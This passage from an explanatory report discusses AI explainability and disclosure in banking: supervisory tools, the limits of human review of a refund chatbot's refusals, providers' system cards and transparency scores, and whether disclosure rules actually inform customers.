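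Some supervisors are also trying to examine models themselves, so that they do not have to rely entirely on a bank's account of its model. In Project Noor, the BIS Innovation Hub is working with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority on prototype tools for this purpose. The tools have the same limits as the explanation methods they use, however, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that supervisors' staff will need training to understand the results.

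### Can human review replace an explanation?

Many proposals rely on employees to catch problems in systems that nobody can explain. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list human oversight among their safeguards. They also summarise 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which recommends human oversight for complex systems that an insurer cannot adequately explain.

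In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had questioned whether human review works. They suggested that it matters more for firms to retain overall accountability.

In the refund case, an employee who reviews the chatbot's refusals could easily fall into the habit of approving them all. If only one refusal in 100 were wrong, the employee would see 99 correct ones for every mistake. This is a bigger problem than the cost of the reviews, which would take about 333 hours a year if the chatbot refused 10,000 refunds and the employee spent two minutes on each. An explanation from the chatbot might strengthen the habit, since people in Kim and colleagues' experiment agreed with wrong answers slightly more often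 when an explanation came with them.

Review works better when the employee has independent evidence. An employee who reads the customer's message and the current card agreement before seeing the chatbot's answer can reach their own decision. The bank can also add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only half, the bank knows that human review is a weak safeguard and can stop presenting it to its regulator as a strong one.

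Overall accountability avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on anyone spotting a particular error. The bank could make a named manager responsible for the chatbot's rate of wrong refusals, whether or not an employee approved them. That manager would have a reason to pay for tests and to switch the chatbot off if the results are poor. Accountability does less for the individual customer, who still needs an employee with the power to overturn the refusal.

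### What providers publish voluntarily

Companies also disclose information that no law requires. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card with most major models, and Google publishes similar documents called model cards. A system card describes what a model can do, how the company tested it and which weaknesses the tests found. Some are more than 100 pages long. A bank can use them to compare models before choosing one, for example by checking how often each model invented facts in its developer's tests.

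The company decides which tests to run and report, and sometimes whether to publish a system card at all. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new one, but the law is mainly about catastrophic risks. A system card also describes the model before a bank adds its own instructions, documents and filters. Few companies also publish their system prompts, and the collection xAI published was missing a sentence.

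The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the broadest measure of voluntary disclosure. It scores each company on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator on which the company discloses enough. The indicators cover how the company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to more demanding indicators and a change in which companies were scored. Still, an average of 40 means that the typical company did not disclose most of what the researchers looked for. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. The companies were especially secretive about their training data, their computing resources and the effects of their models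 after release.

Even a perfect score would show only that a company was transparent, not that it could explain its model's answers.

### When disclosure informs nobody

An organisation can comply with a disclosure rule without helping the people it is supposed to inform. Long before the AI Act, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that people rarely read disclosures of any kind, often misunderstand those they do read, and seldom make better decisions as a result. Lawmakers still like disclosure rules because they cost the state little and hardly anyone opposes them.

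The criticism fits chatbots well. The bank's customer can click past a notice that she is talking to AI, as she does with cookie notices. The European Commission acknowledges this risk, which it calls "banner blindness", and advises providers to adapt notices to the situation. If the customer asks for reasons, the bank might give an answer that may be true but gives her nothing to check, such as "An automated system considered several factors, including your account history."

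Defenders of disclosure can reply that a document may protect people who never read it. Few customers read a bank's accounts, but investors and journalists do, and the bank knows it. A software developer, not an ordinary user of Grok, noticed the missing sentence in xAI's prompts. A supervisor or a court can also use public documents to hold a company to account if it behaves differently from what it disclosed.

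This reply is convincing for system cards, published prompts and technical documentation, which have expert readers. It works less well for the reasons behind a single decision, because usually only the person affected receives them. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, therefore argues that explanations under the article must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively. By that standard, the bank could write:

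"We refused because our records show that we refunded a late fee in March, and clause 7 of your agreement allows one refund a year. Clause 8 lets us make an exception after a hospital stay. If this exception applies to you, you can reply 'review' and an employee will decide."

The customer can check whether she had a refund in March, read both clauses and mention the hospital again. The bank could test such letters by sending sample refusals, some of them wrong, to a few hundred volunteers and counting how many spot the mistake. A vague letter would fail that test even if a lawyer had approved it. But the bank can honestly write the clear version only if it knows that the March refund and clause 7 were the actual grounds for the refusal.
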